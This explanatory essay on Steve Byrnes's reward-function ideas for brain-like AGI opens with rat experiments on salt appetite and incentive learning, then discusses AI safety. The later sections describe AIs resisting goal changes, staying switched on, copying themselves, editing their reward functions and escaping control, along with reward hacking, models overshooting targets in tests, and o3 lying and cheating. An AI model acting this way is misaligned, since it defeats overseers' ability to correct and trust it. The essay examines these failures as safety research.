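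The point about delay is the weaker part of this argument. For Byrnes, the fact that bakeries take orders is part of the world-model, and people can learn it from conversation. Only the appeal of eating the cake has to come from reward. The social point is stronger, because people copy many of their plans from others, and a copied plan may feel just like an original one. But copying doesn't explain why someone who loves marzipan adopts this plan and someone who hates it doesn't. The critic also relies on an inborn reward for other people's approval, which Byrnes would count as another innate drive.

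### Ordering a cake while nauseous

The body's state affects plans as well as tastes. Suppose Byrnes feels nauseous when he picks up the phone to order a cake for next week. His Thought Assessors weakly predict that the call will lead to eating. Because he is nauseous, the Steering Subsystem responds to that prediction with negative valence, so the call seems slightly disgusting. He knows he will feel fine next week and may order the cake anyway, either because its learned valence outweighs the disgust or because he starts to think of himself as a person with foresight, which has positive valence.

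In this example, a change in the body immediately changes how attractive a plan seems. Experiments on rats appear to conflict on whether this happens.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, taught 12 rats that a metal lever and a sound always preceded a squirt of extremely salty water into the mouth. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 of these pairings, the experimenters gave them two drugs that produce an intense appetite for salt, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the lever without any salt water. At its very first appearance the rats approached it, sniffed it and nibbled it, although such strong salt had always disgusted them. A lever that predicted sugar became no more attractive than before, and the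 rats continued to ignore one that predicted nothing. (Byrnes writes that the rats changed almost instantly after the injection, but the appetite had a night to develop. It was their response to the lever that was instant.)

The taste of salt can change from a punishment to a reward. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that salt normally lowers the activity of dopamine neurons in a rat's midbrain below baseline. After sodium depletion, the same taste produces peaks of activity larger than those for sugar.

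A plain temporal-difference learner would have to taste salt in the new state before the lever's value could rise. Robinson and Berridge therefore use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), which adjusts a cue's learned value to the body's state at that moment:

Ṽ(s) = (r + log κ) + γV(s′)

Here r is what the animal has learned about the cue, and κ represents the animal's present state. During training κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the lever keeps its negative value. Salt deprivation raises κ, which can make the total positive. The formula doesn't explain why κ should rise for the salt lever and not for the other two. Robinson and Berridge attribute this difference to the rats' memory of the salty taste.

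*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes an earlier experiment by Dickinson and Dawson. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead, the rats favoured the action that had brought sugar water only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty.

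Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern when they reduced the rats' thirst. They trained thirsty rats to press a lever for a flavoured drink, let them drink as much water as they wanted, and then tested them with a lever that delivered nothing. Rats that had already tried the flavoured drink when they weren't thirsty pressed 40% as often as in their last training session, compared with 107% for rats that had only drunk it when thirsty. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated this kind of result with hungry rats and food pellets in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*.

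### Why the rats behave differently

The traditional explanation distinguishes between cues and actions. According to *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, a change in the body's state directly alters the influence of a cue that an animal associates with an outcome. But an animal that acts to obtain an outcome learns its new value only by experiencing it in the new state.

Byrnes thinks timing explains much of the difference. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, he proposes two ways the body's state can change valence. In one, the feeling of thirst is an input to the valence predictor, which can therefore learn from experience that sugar water is especially good for a thirsty animal. Rats that have never drunk sugar water when thirsty haven't had the chance to learn this.

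The other way depends on the remaining Thought Assessors, which Byrnes calls visceral predictors. When the rat sees the salt lever, they predict that salt is coming, whether or not the rat needs any. If the rat's body lacks salt, even for the first time, a hardwired rule in the Steering Subsystem responds to this prediction with positive valence.

Byrnes thinks that visceral predictions fade quickly, and much faster than predictions of valence, when a delay or distraction comes before the outcome. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt water arrived as it retracted. In the sugar water experiments, a rat had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. The thought of pressing still had valence, but the rat had learned it in its earlier state.

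Early incentive-learning research supports Byrnes on this point. Some rats learned to get food when hungry and were then tested when full. They kept pressing the lever but did not go to the food dispenser, which they could enter only by opening a flap. Opening a flap is as much a learned action as pressing a lever, so the traditional distinction does not easily explain this result. Byrnes's explanation predicts it, because the food behind the flap is only a moment away. The smell of food might have deterred the rats, but he reports that a 1995 follow-up found that experience in the new state mattered slightly for almost immediate outcomes and more for distant ones.

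Dickinson once noticed something similar in himself. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon, then drank too much wine and vomited. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon and felt no nausea until he saw it on the stalls. When he put some in his mouth, he gagged. Byrnes added in January 2026 that his own account of this case was oversimplified, because after the gagging even the distant idea of watermelon would probably have made Dickinson nauseous. Some visceral predictions in humans must therefore extend further into the future, as the example of the nauseous phone call also implies.

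In a 1983 experiment that looks like counterevidence, salt-deprived rats immediately pressed a lever more often, although they had to walk to their drink. But they pressed just as often if the lever had previously opened the door to plain water and the door to salt water had opened by itself. Byrnes infers that the rats had come to associate the whole cage with salt, and that their general excitement led them to press the most obvious thing in it.

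Byrnes isn't certain about the 2013 experiment either. The rats might occasionally have been slightly short of salt and generalised from those occasions. Rats do generalise in this way. Thirsty rats value very dilute sugar water without any special experience, perhaps because it tastes like the plain water they have always drunk.

### What a programmer can reward

Evolution could build a rule about salt because the tongue detects salt. As Byrnes notes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the source code of a brain-like AGI will also have a slot for a reward function, which programmers could fill with a rule about sugar on an artificial tongue or anything else a sensor can measure. They couldn't simply write a rule that rewards human flourishing, because the AGI's concept of flourishing won't exist when they write the code, and later it will be hard to find among many gigabytes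 of unlabelled patterns. This is a form of the symbol-grounding problem, the question of how a symbol in a mind or machine comes to refer to something in the world.

The programmers must therefore rely on credit assignment to connect the reward to the concept they have in mind. Roughly, whichever thought is active when the reward arrives gets the credit. After the first bite of prinsesstårta, that thought might be of this cake, anything with marzipan, the bakery or birthdays. Each could explain the same sweet taste, but they lead to different plans. People can get credit assignment badly wrong. The neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett once felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, but later that evening she realised she was getting the flu.

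Early mistakes in assigning credit can persist, because once a concept predicts the reward accurately, the prediction error δ is close to zero and a more suitable concept that appears later earns little credit. Credit can also spread from a goal to the means of reaching it. Byrnes, for example, used to take out his phone to check Twitter, and after enough repetitions he found himself reaching for the phone without knowing why.

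A Thought Assessor learns from the Steering Subsystem's corrections, so programmers could train one to track human flourishing only if their own code could already recognise whether people were flourishing.

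## Should an AGI be given drives like hunger?

The programmers of a brain-like AGI could reward anything their code can measure, so they would have to choose what to reward. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the options into three categories.

Category A contains the drives that a mind needs to become generally intelligent. Byrnes's tentative example is curiosity. An AGI that already knows a lot could seek new information because that helps it design a better solar cell, but a newly started one hasn't yet learned that seeking information helps. Curiosity alone might leave it studying patterns in clouds forever, so Byrnes would add something like the mechanism in a newborn's brainstem that directs attention to faces. *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, suggests that programmers may not need to build in even curiosity, because large systems will learn to be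 curious if curiosity helps them earn reward.

Category B contains all the other human drives, such as hunger, pain, disgust, awe and the social instincts. Byrnes uses "social instincts" to mean the innate drives behind compassion, guilt, fairness and the wish for approval. He argues that general intelligence doesn't depend on these instincts, because he has known high-functioning sociopaths who made elaborate plans and could explain what honour requires, but didn't care about honour.

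Category C contains drives that no animal has. A programmer might reward an AGI for increasing a company's bank balance, inventing a better solar cell or doing whatever its supervisor wants, although nobody knows how to code the last one.

Byrnes expects developers to use categories A and C by default. They can't do without A, but they don't need B, and nobody has worked out how the brain produces altruism. Category C is the obvious way to get an AI to do a job. He says that any machine-learning researcher asked for a program that makes money will write a reward function involving a bank balance.

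### How the bank-balance reward fails

Byrnes thinks a bank-balance reward would work for a while. An AI of modest ability might raise the balance by setting better prices or chasing unpaid invoices, as the owner hoped. A more capable one would find that it could also borrow money or hack into the bank's website.

This is specification gaming, which means scoring high on the reward as written without doing what its author wanted. Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025) describes a program that was rewarded for designing fast-moving creatures. It designed very tall ones that reached high speeds by falling over.

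The owner could add a penalty for hacking, but code can only penalise what it detects. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying sounds wise, but as a reward function it is identical to a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds foolish.

A well-chosen reward can fail too, because the agent plans with its learned value function. The agent may learn a goal that fits the rewards seen in training but differs from the intended one, which is called goal misgeneralization. Byrnes illustrates the gap between the two functions with people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. The drug would bring a strong reward, but they refuse it because their value function rates taking it as bad. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their own reward function.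 We may admire them for it, but if an AGI edited its reward function, its programmer could no longer predict what it would want.

An AI that had earned all its rewards from sales might come to value selling for its own sake, and keep selling even at a loss. Byrnes expects the AI to unlearn most such errors, since it would keep learning and the losses would bring negative reward. The dangerous exceptions are actions that can't be undone and options that the AI avoids trying. If it edits its reward function or copies itself to other computers, any negative reward may come too late to correct the mistake.

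Instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to favour the same means, makes both failures worse. An AI that wants a high balance next year and one that wants better solar cells both have reasons to acquire resources, stay switched on and stop anyone changing their goals. Byrnes therefore expects AIs with such drives to try to escape human control once they can.

### The robot that wants to recharge

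The reader who asked Byrnes about salt appetite in rats also asked whether AI agents could benefit from homeostatic drives. Byrnes was "a bit skeptical", and gave the example of a robot with a built-in wish to recharge its battery. He expects robots to become dangerously powerful eventually, and he doesn't want them to have any built-in motivation beyond something like acting ethically or doing what their supervisor wants. A robot without the built-in wish to recharge would still do so as a means to an end.

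On most days, a robot that recharges only to serve its supervisor would behave like a robot with the equivalent of hunger. But if the supervisor wanted the robot to run down and stay off, only the one with the equivalent of hunger would have a reason to look for a socket.

### The case for machines that can have enough

Slime Mold Time Mold take almost the opposite view. They think reward functions are inherently dangerous, mainly because no amount of reward is enough for an agent that maximises it. They argue that humans and animals are feedback controllers, which can rest once their errors reach zero. For example, somebody lying on a beach in Tahiti with a drink, in air and water of the perfect temperature, is mostly content to stay there.

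In one thought experiment, the US Postal Service builds an AI. If the AI earns a reward for each delivery, it will keep seeking more deliveries by any available means, which would probably destroy humanity. If it minimises delivery time instead, it might stage a coup to prevent anyone from sending packages, but it would then stop acting. Controllers can overreact, oscillate or explode, but engineers know how to make them stable and already use them in satellites and nuclear plants.

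A commenter pointed out that the second AI in the example might seize as much matter as possible to make sure nobody could ever send a package again. Slime Mold Time Mold themselves concede that Hitler was a controller in their sense. They also warn against controllers that regulate a rate of growth, because a greenhouse AI told to double the number of plants every week would soon need the whole universe.

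Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, has developed the idea in more detail. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes giving an AI several goals, each with a target that it can overshoot as well as miss. A simple version resembles the homeostatic reward formula for animals:

U = −(w₁(x₁ − t₁)² + w₂(x₂ − t₂)² + …)

Here x is the present level of each quantity, t is its target and w is its importance. Suppose food and water matter equally. Being 4 units short of food with exactly enough water scores −16, while being 2 units short of each scores −8. The agent therefore does best by working on whichever need is further from its target. An AI with a target of 100 paperclips should make about 100 and then stop.

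Pihlakas also expects such an agent to accept correction more easily. Its designers would build it to assume that people may change its targets, so it would have little reason to plan far ahead or defend its current ones. He admits that researchers still need to work out and test how to make the agent accept new targets without it manipulating anyone.

The proposal responds to a broader objection, that an agent which maximises any single number will push whatever raises that number most easily to an extreme. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, cites *Scalar reward is not enough*, a 2022 paper in which Vamplew and colleagues argue for several separate objectives, including safety. But the danger lies more in how the number is calculated than in there being only one. If an agent simply adds up food and water, a large surplus of water can compensate for starvation. The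 squared formula also produces a single number, but it doesn't have this fault.

### What happened in the experiments

Pihlakas built a set of small simulated worlds to test whether agents can pursue bounded goals. In the simplest, an agent moves around a grid of 25 squares and eats. In a harder version, it loses points whenever its internal food level is too low or too high, and another version adds drink. He trained three standard reinforcement learning algorithms for about a million steps each, then compared them with random moves, rules written by hand and the language model GPT-4o mini. The average scores were as follows:

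| Task | Random moves | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food within limits | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink within limits | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

The learners did almost perfectly when more food was always better, but no better than chance when they could have too much of it. GPT-4o mini had only one trial per task, while each trained agent had 100. Keeping the same layout throughout helped slightly, and the best score on the limited food task rose to −72.91.

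Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the grid and gave two language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, numbers to manage. Each task had ten runs of 100 steps. The models could mostly keep one fluctuating quantity near its target. With two independent quantities, they often began well, then drove one far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 5 more units at almost every step than it had at the step before, until it was adding 325 at a time. It finished 10,978 units above the target, although its instructions and the feedback on its score both marked excess as harmful.

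In another task, the models had to divide ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to one goal from the eleventh step onwards and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint about balance improved the results considerably but didn't prevent every failure. One of Pihlakas and Kuriakose's hypotheses is that the models were copying their own recent actions.

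These results show that a bounded reward doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour. They don't test whether a capable agent with bounded goals would be safe, because the trained agents hadn't mastered the task and the language models had learned their habits elsewhere. Both language models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. The success of the handwritten rules supports Slime Mold Time Mold's claim that controllers work well, at least when a programmer already knows what the agent should do. *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* (2025) reports that a simulated robot that balanced needs such as energy, hydration and security was more efficient and stable than one that couldn't sense its internal state.

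Pihlakas also works on aintelope, a project that grew out of Byrnes's research programme. In *Brain-like AGI project "aintelope"* (2022), three people from Hamburg announced a plan to program simple instincts into simulated agents and test whether a few such instincts could produce something like altruism or honesty. They had already built a toy world and collected more than 60 candidate instincts. The *aintelope project update* of February 2024 describes hackathons, new funding and experiments on learning speed, but no finding about altruism.

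### Do Byrnes's replies work against a design with many goals?

In *Re SMTM*, Byrnes notes that maximising X is the same as minimising −X, so it makes no difference whether we say "maximise" or "minimise". But some quantities, such as a squared error, have a best possible value (zero, in this case), and others, such as a bank balance, don't. His other replies address this difference.

One of them distinguishes regulation from open-ended planning. A warehouse manager with too much stock can order a little less and reach the right amount through small corrections. Making a billion dollars requires comparing very different strategies, and people want AGI for work of that kind. This applies to Pihlakas's design too. He accepts that some goals, such as accumulating money, have no upper limit, and wants their returns to diminish. But returns can keep diminishing without ever reaching zero. If an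 AI values money by its logarithm, going from one billion dollars to two billion is worth as much to it as going from one dollar to two.

Byrnes also argues that even if one company builds an AI that stops when the result is good enough, another will build a tireless one because it earns more. This is a problem for any cautious design, but it doesn't show that the cautious AI would be dangerous. In *faul_sname's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, faul_sname doubts that tireless agents would win, arguing that homeostatic agents have an advantage wherever cooperation is beneficial, and that an unbounded agent posing as one would constantly have to work out which needs to fake and when to stop pretending.

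That advantage could disappear if the AI no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* discusses a related idea, giving AIs the things they want that are easy to provide. It warns that this might make them try less hard, and that there would still be a high risk of AIs taking control if they were vastly more powerful than humanity.

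Byrnes's next reply is weaker against Pihlakas. He says that an AI that is merely lazy might delete the lazy part of its code or make a copy without it, since this takes little effort and gives slightly better results. But an AI that counts excess as harm has a reason not to make a copy that would overshoot its targets. It could still want a copy that never tires of making the last small correction or checking that it has 100 paperclips. Pihlakas recognises this danger in safety checks and wants to limit those too. In a comment under *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, he adds that the main agent would be legally responsible for what its sub-agents do, but this would restrain only an AI that people could still hold to account.

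Byrnes's strongest example is Joe, a startup founder with two young children. A mob boss credibly threatens to murder them in exactly ten years. Joe will gather money for guards, befriend the police chief, stay alive, and avoid drugs or meditation that might make him care less. His goal is bounded, because he wants two living children and no more, but protecting them gives him reasons to seek power for a decade. His other needs would slow him down without changing his mind. Joe is a counterexample to Pihlakas's argument and to Slime Mold Time Mold's claim that controllers such as humans don't have a problem with instrumental convergence, since people with free time mostly watch television. Pihlakas could reply that his agents wouldn't plan ten years ahead. That would prevent Joe's behaviour, but it would also rule out much of the long-term work people want from AGI.

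Byrnes points out that he has eaten 40,000 meals and still wants another. He uses this to warn against assuming that an AI with a decent solar cell would find it absurd to pursue a slightly better one. The example shows that a need that can be satisfied today can return every day, but it is a poor example of insatiability, since nobody wants 40,000 meals at once. Pihlakas acknowledges that needs can return and suggests limiting how fast an agent may pursue them. Even with that limit, the agent would have a reason to secure tomorrow's supply, just as Joe has a reason to secure his children's future.

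### What Byrnes would copy instead

Byrnes thinks social and moral drives keep most people from seeking power ruthlessly by making them want to follow norms and fit in. He would therefore look to the social instincts for ideas about an AGI's reward function. They show that a reward function can lead to compassion, at least sometimes.

Byrnes thinks compassion avoids the problem with penalties for getting caught, because it responds to thoughts as well as events. Innate brainstem circuits detect faces and voices, and use them to train a predictor that recognises when another person is present. When nobody is there, the predictor stops learning but keeps running. The thought of a distant friend in pain can therefore feel bad, and the brain doesn't gradually learn that harming absent friends is fine. An AI whose reward depends only on visible behaviour lacks this protection.

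Byrnes calls this account a set of hypotheses that needs much more experimental data, especially maps of the brain's wiring. Copying the instincts would also be risky, because an AGI might feel compassion for other AIs but not for humans, and because human instincts include jealousy and the desire for status. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) explores a simpler route that starts from something like hunger. It rewards simulated agents for keeping their own bodily states near a setpoint, and links these states between agents to encourage them to help each other.

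In a 2025 essay, Byrnes calls for a field devoted to such questions. If programmers reversed AlphaZero's rewards, which would take only a tiny change in code, it would become superb at losing instead of winning. Yet he says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. Neuroscientists interested in AI likewise study the cortex and neglect the hypothalamus. He wants researchers to find a reward function that would make an AGI care about human welfare, or to show that none exists.

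### Language models are helpful without any of this

Current language models are mostly helpful, although nobody has given them drives like hunger or compassion. Byrnes argues that aligning a brain-like AGI is a different and much harder problem than aligning a language model. He attributes most of the good behaviour of language models to their training on human text, which teaches them to produce what people would write. In a brain-like AGI, prediction only builds the world-model, and reward determines what the system tries to do.

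A commenter under the essay thinks Byrnes underestimates the role of reward in language models. The commenter argues that training on text gives a model many possible ways to behave, and later reinforcement learning selects among them. Developers already use complicated reward functions for this, in which another model judges answers against a written document such as Anthropic's constitution. Byrnes accepts that his warnings would apply to future language models if their abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

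The helpfulness also has exceptions. Byrnes discusses lying and cheating by OpenAI's o3 in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*. He says it isn't clear that o3 ever earned reward for cheating. Its training might instead have made it ruthless about reaching goals in general, which then showed up as lying once people used it.

Byrnes's reply also depends on language models not becoming AGI. In 2025 he wrote that they were not AGI because they can't found and run companies as humans can. He added that a person learns to drive in a week, while teaching an AI to drive took 15 years and $5 billion. Commenters objected that the person already has years of experience of the world, and that engineers designed roads for human drivers.

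Language models have been getting better at long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found in March 2025 that the best models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and that the length of task they could manage was growing rapidly. By late 2026, AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Founding and running a company takes years, so this progress doesn't settle whether language models could do it.
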